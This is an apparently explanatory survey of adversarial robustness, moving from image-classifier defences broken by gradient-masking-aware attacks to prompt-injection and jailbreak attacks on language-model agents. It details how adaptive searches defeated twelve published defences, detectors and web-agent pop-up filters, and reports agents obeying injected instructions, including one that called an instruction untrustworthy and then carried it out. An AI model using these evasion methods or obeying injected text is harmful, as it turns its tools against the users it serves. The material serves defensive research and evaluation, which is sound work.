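A defence can stop PGD without making the classifier more robust. In gradient masking, the defence makes the gradients useless to the attack, but other methods can still find adversarial inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested for gradient masking in nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on it, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's own paper had set on the attacker.

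Each cause required a different attack. Some defences put a step before the classifier that has no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs this step as normal when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, the approximation can be to leave the input unchanged. Other defences transform the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is misleading for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws, as a patch designer does. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker either rewrites the problem in terms of other variables or again uses a smooth approximation.

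| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Varies the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

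The first and last rows are for CIFAR-10 and the others are for ImageNet, so the rows are not directly comparable. Adversarial training alone kept nearly 50% accuracy, so adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust. The network with thermometer encoding had been trained against a weak attack, which left it unprepared for a strong one. The random resizing paper dismissed optimising over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues only needed to average over samples.

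Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' method, in line with the original claim.

There were often signs of masking before anyone built a special attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack isn't working properly. Thermometer encoding's developers had reported 67% accuracy against black-box attacks using transferred images and 80% against their white-box attack. Masking is also likely if one large step succeeds more often than many small ones, if random sampling finds failures that PGD missed, or if raising ε doesn't raise the success rate. With no limit on ε, an attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the image entirely. Athalye and colleagues warn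 that these checks may not catch every case.

The problem persisted after 2018. One newer defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of its randomness. Stronger attacks have had much the same effect on defended language models.

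### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Building a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the people proposing a defence have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong default with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based random search that uses no gradients, so it helps to expose gradient masking.

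An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because different attacks fool the classifier on different images. If one attack fools it on 60 images out of 100 and another on 50, with 30 in common, together they fool it on 80. Robust accuracy is then 20%, whereas testing with only the stronger attack would have given 40%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to models under fixed limits. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack produced lower robustness figures than almost all those it was compared with. The leaderboard generally excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying, because a standard attack is unreliable against them. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy obtained for each model.

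| Test set and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy of the top model | Robust accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | July 2026 |

An undefended network in the CIFAR-10 table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method has 44.04% robust accuracy, two points below what they claimed in 2017, an unusually small drop for a defence. The top model also uses adversarial training, with a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, remains much harder.

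The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which ranked models by AutoAttack score. Its top-ranked model uses MeanSparse, which is added to a trained network to suppress small variations inside it. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an adaptive attack using a smooth approximation cut its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack cut its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Its ImageNet score may therefore be slightly too high. Another CIFAR-10 defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial images made against the model it was built on. AutoAttack has made gross overstatements of robustness rarer, but new types of defence still need to be tested with attacks designed for them.

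Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary classifiers and found a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered images than the leaderboard suggests. The top CIFAR-10 model there is only about one point less accurate than the undefended one. Where Bunzel could find figures for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the test. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.5%, so the top robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections and did not rerun the models, so small differences mean little. He also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the 2026 tables describe the field as it was about two years earlier.

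### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a classifier fails, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. Certified robustness methods can prove this for a given input and perturbation limit. Randomised smoothing, a widely used method that Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, works with any classifier, however complicated.

The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose f gives label A to a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must still return A for much of the new one.

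To find the guaranteed minimum, assume the worst about f. The region where f returns A must contain a fraction p of the old cloud, and in the worst case it contains as little as possible of the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the region to contain a fraction p of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. The shift moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it. The new probability of A is therefore at least

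Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely class. The radius is then R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], which reduces to the first formula when p_B = 1 − p_A.

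For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 in the two-class case, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. In practice the tester has to estimate p by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.866, which gives a radius of about 0.55. More samples narrow the difference but require running the network more often. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but noisier images are harder to classify, so p usually falls.

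The certificate means that the label won't change within R, but the label may still be wrong. It holds for one input at a time and for the smoothed classifier, not for f by itself. R is measured in the ℓ2 norm, so 0.64 is a smaller radius than it may sound. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, well outside that radius. If the attacker moves every value by the same amount, 0.64 covers about 3/255. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than half of one brightness level. A rotation or a printed patch normally falls far outside the radius. The proof also takes f as given, so the certificate doesn't protect against poisoned training data, which changes f itself.

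Other methods calculate bounds on a network's output directly. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model trained for this. The model is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The proof gives far more certainty than an attack alone can, but the model classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. The software that produces such proofs can also be wrong, and Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

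### Whether real attackers make small changes

Critics object that people attacking a deployed system seldom have any reason to stay within ε. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. McAfee's tape was plainly visible. In 2004, researchers described spammers getting past filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and the phishing attackers in the NIST report used equally simple edits. Malware writers have even more freedom, because nobody looks at the bytes of a program. Researchers have added harmless content to malicious Windows files until detectors passed them, and some of the altered files also got past commercial antivirus products. The altered program must still run, but it can do so after thousands of bytes have changed.

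Robustness to small-norm changes also transfers poorly to other attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection under other measures of distance. Dai and colleagues, in work that Talluri reviews, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

The small-change model fits some attacks better. Someone uploading a banned photograph wants a filter to miss it and people to see the same picture, which is close to the problem that ε describes. Around 2007, some spammers who sent their text as images added random noise to stop software from reading it. The small-norm test is also useful when it doesn't match what an attacker would do. Mądry and colleagues chose it as a precise starting point and called for better measures of what people perceive as similar. A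 classifier that fails after an invisible change will also fail against anyone free to make that change or a larger one. The fixed limit also allowed Athalye and colleagues to show conclusively that published defences didn't work.

The critics seem right that a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 does not predict what share of attacks a deployed content filter will stop. But the optimisation doesn't depend on a norm. A team testing a malware detector can keep the same maximisation and replace "all changes no larger than ε" with "all edits that leave the program working", if it can check automatically that each edited program still works.

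## Attacking language models and agents with text

Someone attacking a language model has even more freedom than a malware writer. The text doesn't have to stay within ε of an original, so the attacker can use any string that produces the desired jailbreak or prompt injection. With so many strings allowed, some probably work, but finding one is harder than finding an adversarial image.

### Why gradients work poorly on text

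PGD can change a pixel's brightness from 103 to 105 and the result is still valid. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so an attacker with the weights can compute which change to those numbers would make the output they want more likely. But the changed numbers almost never match a real token, so the attacker has to substitute a nearby token, which may not have the predicted effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour a great deal.

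Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou and colleagues, 2023) is the standard attack of this kind. It takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Trying every suffix is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Hofer and colleagues, who found attacks like GCG less effective on larger and newer models.

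This changes who the best attacker is. In image research, a short program running PGD could break most defences far more reliably than any person, whereas in ordinary computer security, people find most new attacks and use software to help them. Nasr and colleagues think language models are closer to ordinary security, and that researchers misjudged them for several years by treating them like image classifiers.

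### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks on language models share a loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by sending it to the defended system and measuring how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, and go round again.

Scoring causes the most trouble. If the score records only success or failure, the attacker is searching at random until an attempt succeeds. This happened in the tests for *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection. The researchers ran a published adaptive attack against their defence and others, and the score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence. They did not count this as robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

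Attackers prefer scores with partial credit. Kurakin and colleagues, who try to make a model call a particular tool, give 0.4 for calling the right tool and divide the other 0.6 among its arguments. Nasr and colleagues have a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, and also show the attacker what the target wrote. With partial credit, however, an attacker can raise the score without getting closer to the goal. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacking models did this by repeating a target phrase over and over, so they checked successful attacks by hand.

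The loop takes four main forms, which differ mostly in how they produce candidates:

| Form | Where candidates come from | Access needed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Token swaps that the gradient favours | Weights and gradients | Very many queries for a short text | Poor, and worse on newer models |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model, whose weights change to make high-scoring texts more likely | Outputs | Training a model | Often high, but the model tends to settle on a few wordings |
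| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites the best earlier candidates | Outputs | Tens to hundreds of queries per task, plus calls to the rewriting and grading models | High on many systems, but varies between runs |
| Human | People who try something, watch what happens and revise it | Outputs | Prizes or wages, and time | Highest in the 2025 tests, but varies between people |

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses when describing attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attack "iterative-adaptive" if it changes the text from one query to the next, and "defense-adaptive" if it is built around a particular defence. An off-the-shelf search can be iterative-adaptive even if nobody considered how the defence works. Most of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* are adaptive in both senses.

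### Twelve defences and the attacks that beat them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released a study of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They gave their reinforcement learning attacker the methods section of the defence's paper. It ran 32 sessions on each test case, with five tries per session, and saw the output and score after each try. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite candidate attacks and stopped after 800 queries.

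In the table below, the search results for the first two defences and the four detectors are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
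| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | The same, for agents | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector that screens text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
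| Data Sentinel | Checks that untrusted text doesn't stop a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags any tool call that recurs | Search | 95% |

The successful attacks exploited how each defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the search produced injections that presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's task. The search attack on the detectors had access to their confidence scores and produced bland office notes, which a detector can't flag without also flagging many genuine ones. The attack on Data Sentinel kept the secret key intact and redefined the terms of the task.

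MELON runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the retrieved text. The attack search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B without any information about this defence. With information about how MELON works, the search produced injections that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

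Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early attempts to protect image classifiers. Those attempts trained on a fixed set of adversarial images and, unlike Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, failed against new ones.

The most quoted result is that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching went from about 1% attack success under static attacks to over 95% under search. That is a fair account of one base model but a poor one of the others. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, first with a fixed attack and then with search:

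| Base model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

MetaSecAlign's static rates are low mostly because it is a version of Llama already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini and plain Llama, the two prompting defences did little even against the static attack. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without the defences, but search still succeeded on about half of the tasks or more. GPT-5 Mini was also the only model on which Spotlighting made much difference to the search.

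Nasr and colleagues warn against using their percentages to rank the defences, because they tested most of them on whatever benchmark the original paper had used. RPO's 98% is for harmful requests and StruQ's result is for getting a model to print a chosen phrase, so neither is comparable with the figures for agents. They also assume an attacker with a large budget, because they were testing whether each defence works at all, not measuring the resources needed to break it.

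A defence that only makes attacks take more effort could still be useful, so the assumption matters. The paper's own counts suggest that attacks often needed few queries. Counting only successful searches, the median was 14 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, and no combination of model and defence had a median above 110. Even 14 queries may be difficult for a real attacker, because each one needs a response from the defended system. An attacker who can open an account on the same service can practise there, but one who attacks a private assistant through a single email has to rely on text developed elsewhere, which may not work.

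### Five hundred people and $20,000

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the defences, and each paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. Participants wrote the text the agent would find, watched the agent reason and call tools, and tried again. They didn't know whether a defence was running. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people kept working on a challenge after beating it.

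Participants beat every challenge, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Most submissions still failed. Against Spotlighting, the success rate ranged from 0.4% to 43.7% depending on the model, so the number of tries an attacker gets greatly affects the result.

On the 29 scenarios tried by both people and the search attack, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. At the time, a company with money for only one kind of test would probably have learned more from a contest than from a single automated run, but attack software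 has improved since then.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

An agent that reads email, web pages and files takes in text from strangers. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that most later studies of this problem use. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools, such as one that sends a payment, and made-up data for the tools to work on.

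A test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the bank, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, while the attacker wants money sent to another account. The test then runs as follows:

1. The software writes the attacker's text into a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the file with the bill.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it, calling whichever tools it chooses.
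3. The agent reads the file, and the attacker's text with it.
4. When the agent stops, ordinary code compares the simulated accounts before and after. One check looks for the user's payment and another for the attacker's.

Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks instead of a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the benchmark also runs each attacker's goal on its own, as if a user had asked for it. If an agent can't carry out a goal even on request, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

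The bank has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which make 144 pairs. All four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- **Utility without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
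- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Suppose an agent completes 12 of the 16 banking tasks when nobody interferes (75% utility). Under attack, it carries out the attacker's goal in 36 of the 144 pairs (25%) and completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal in 90 (62.5%). In the other 18 it does neither, perhaps because it noticed the injection and stopped. A tester who reports only attack success would count those 18 as successful defences, even though the user's task was not done. Refusing is usually the right response to a jailbreak, but the user in a prompt injection has asked for something legitimate and should still get it.

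Weak agents can also look safe. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. No agent in those tests completed more than 66% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, but these scores are now out of date. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks and warned that the supplied ones were generic, but many papers on defences used them anyway.

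AgentDojo is also simple in ways that favour some defences. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes longer tasks and third-party instructions that the agent should follow, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An agent that ignored every instruction in retrieved text might do well on AgentDojo but fail to follow the assembly steps in a manual.

### Low static rates on small models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) repeats the comparison between static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. It tests seven defences on two small open-weight models, using five static attacks and six adaptive ones. The results below are for Qwen3-4B. RETA, in the last row, is the paper's own defence.

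| Defence | Highest static attack success | Highest adaptive attack success | Utility under static attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 59.2% | 60.8% |

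PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all look strong against static attacks, but PIGuard lets through half of the adaptive ones. Averaged over the seven existing defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Part of the rise comes from the choice of test cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so the researchers ran them on 40 pairs, compared with 420 for the static attacks, and they picked pairs on which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. The undefended model's highest rate rose by 11 points between the two columns, while PIGuard's rose by 44, so case selection alone is unlikely to explain PIGuard's increase.

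He and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' reliance on wording. A filter trained on injections phrased as orders will miss the same request written as a passing remark about what the team has agreed, even though both lead to the same tool call. The user's request is the one thing an outsider can't reword, so they trained RETA to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from that request.

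They also found that training on automatically generated attacks can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. An attacking model rewarded only for success finds a wording that works and keeps producing variations on it. In a pilot run, training a defender on such attacks raised the success rate of a different family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore also rewards the attacker for using strategies that differ from those in its earlier attacks.

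The 7.5% in the table is three successful attacks out of 40. RETA's designers ran the test themselves and stopped their search at 200 queries, where Nasr and colleagues allowed 800, so a determined outsider might well succeed more often. In some runs with RETA, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. In others, it treated retrieved text as so untrustworthy that it ignored details the user's task needed, such as a required parameter. Under adaptive attack, RETA completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign.

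How much a single defence reduces a model's utility varies between studies. When there was no attack, PIGuard left Qwen3-4B's utility roughly unchanged, but in the tests by Nasr and colleagues it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 74% to 39%. A company considering a detector should measure this loss on its own tasks.

Adding more detectors is a common response to adaptive attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that one of his own detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none afterwards. Attacks adapted to a second detector all got past it, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20. The test was small, was run by the software's developer, and included no attacks adapted to the full set. Nasr and colleagues did attack combinations of detectors, and got through. They still recommend detectors because they take few resources and stop careless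 attackers.

### Pop-ups that hijack web agents

Some agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, so an attacker can also target them with text inside an image. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with pop-ups. Earlier benchmarks used pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task, and several defences stop nearly all of those. The new pop-ups contain no suspicious text, only requests for the agent to confirm that it is human, sign in again or allow notifications. The harm comes from where the button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show.

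The researchers made 180 pages for each of two types of agent by combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in form and granting a permission. One type of agent works from screenshots alone, and the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. For the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the pop-up's text and adjusted its background for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and its responses.

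Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded in 91.87% of runs against screenshot-only agents and 91.99% against the others. These averages are not mainly a gap between static and adaptive attacks, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded in about 90% of runs with no defence at all, and most defences made almost no difference to that. The large rises were confined to the few that had helped:

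| Defence | Agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard detected the fixed pop-ups largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders around the test pages triggered that check. An attacker who could choose the background had little difficulty evading SnapGuard.

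DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. That seems closer to the right test, but DeAction also stopped the agent that reads page elements in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. After Zhang and colleagues retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, it stopped all the fixed attacks but raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. A sign-in prompt from a thief can look exactly like one from the website, and a detector can't tell the two apart without information about where the button leads.

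The adapted pages also worked on two other small models that the attacker had never queried, with average success rates of 83.9% to 94.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial agents, which may be more resistant.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Training and detection are meant to stop the model from obeying hostile text. Other designs restrict what can happen when it does. The best known, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

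In the unpaid bill example, CaMeL writes a short program from the user's request alone: open the file, find the amount and the recipient, and send the payment. Text in the file can't add a step to this program, so an injected instruction to forward the user's bank statements has no effect. An injection might still change the recipient, because the program takes that from the file. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. The policy might forbid payments to an account number from an untrusted file unless the user confirms it.

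The fixed plan's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues therefore left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests, since the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

The guarantee covers only what the agent does, so a hostile letter could still make a summary of itself false. It also depends on a good policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sympathetic reply, objects that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. Much of a Python program's behavior is determined only when it runs, which makes it difficult to prove in advance where data can flow. The reply points to FlowCaml, an older language that checks data-flow rules before a program starts.

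A stronger objection, from people who work on training and detection, is that many useful tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to read a colleague's email and do what the colleague asks, the plan depends on the email. Nasr and colleagues say that designs like CaMeL suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, though their paper doesn't measure the loss. He and colleagues add that AgentDojo can't settle the matter. In some of its tasks a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant, so a tester learns nothing, and in others the plan withholds information that the agent needs. They want tasks that an agent can complete only by using untrusted text, with checks that distinguish using the text from obeying it.

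Supporters of restriction can answer that the other defences also have drawbacks, as PIGuard and the retrained WARD show, and stop working when the attacker adapts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that a company can add restrictions even if it cannot retrain the model. Ordinary sandboxing, which limits the programs and networks an agent can reach, is not enough by itself. If the agent is allowed to send email, an injection can make it put private data in a plausible message. A check on where the data came from can block that message and let the others through.

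Newer designs are meant to preserve more of what the agent can do. Munirathinam lists several from 2026, including ClawGuard, which blocks tool calls that break rules the user has confirmed for the session, and Prismata, which sets trust levels as the agent works and confines low-trust actions. Designs like these let the agent change its plan after reading something, but their protection depends on how good the rules are.

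The two approaches can also work together, with a detector screening what comes in and a policy controlling what goes out. For an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, the policy seems better to rely on. Static attacks may get past a detector 5% of the time while adaptive attacks get past it 50% of the time, and the higher rate stays unknown until someone tries an adaptive attack.

### Developers' own figures

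The newest developer figures are from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They write that fewer than 1% of attacks from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In that contest, people had got past the defences of every kind of leading model. By mid-2025, simple fixed attacks had largely stopped working on new models.

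But those are static transfer attacks, developed against other models and not adapted to the newer ones. Kurakin and colleagues say such scores don't mean the problem is solved, and they built a stronger attacker to show it.

Teams of AI agents run the attack as an evolutionary search, with each team starting from a different strategy. The agents write injections, test them, post notes on a shared whiteboard and look at the best attempts from other teams. When an injection succeeds, the software stores its text and strategy for later runs. The tests use 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the target agent call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might be made to log somebody's vital signs.

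This attacker reliably got models to follow injected instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Every target did worse as the model behind the attacking agents got stronger. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had very little resistance, despite high scores on tests of general ability.

Most of the attacker's goals in these scenarios are harmless, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model might go along with an odd but innocent request and still refuse to send money to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model can tell whose instructions to follow, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also point out that individually harmless steps can combine into an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. The team switched off the protections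 that Google puts around Gemini, so the finished products may do better than the models tested.

Outsiders will have difficulty checking any of this, because most researchers who build adaptive attackers keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one, Siren, that anyone can download and rerun, and it had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. A customer who tested a new model with Siren would probably see a reassuringly low success rate, but that would reflect Siren's weakness more than the model's robustness.

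## What an attack success rate shows

A weak attack such as Siren yields a low attack success rate against almost any model, but the rate also depends on the tester's other choices, such as whether to count attempts or tasks. Suppose a tester tries to make the bank's assistant do 50 forbidden things, such as revealing another customer's balance, and makes 20 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 40 succeed, spread across 15 of the 50 tasks. The tester can correctly report the attack success rate as 4% of attempts or 30% of tasks.

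How a tester recognises success can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, with the same 50 harmful requests each time. They judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each answer a risk score. A language model judge checks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The table shows the share of requests on which three of the methods succeeded, averaged over the models.

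| Jailbreak method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first among the eight methods by the first two measures and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help an attacker. The 96% figure is therefore clearly useless as a measure of harm. The 2.7% figure may also be inaccurate, because nobody had checked the language model judge against human labels for this task.

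### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds within 10 attempts with probability 9.6%, and within 100 attempts with probability 63%.

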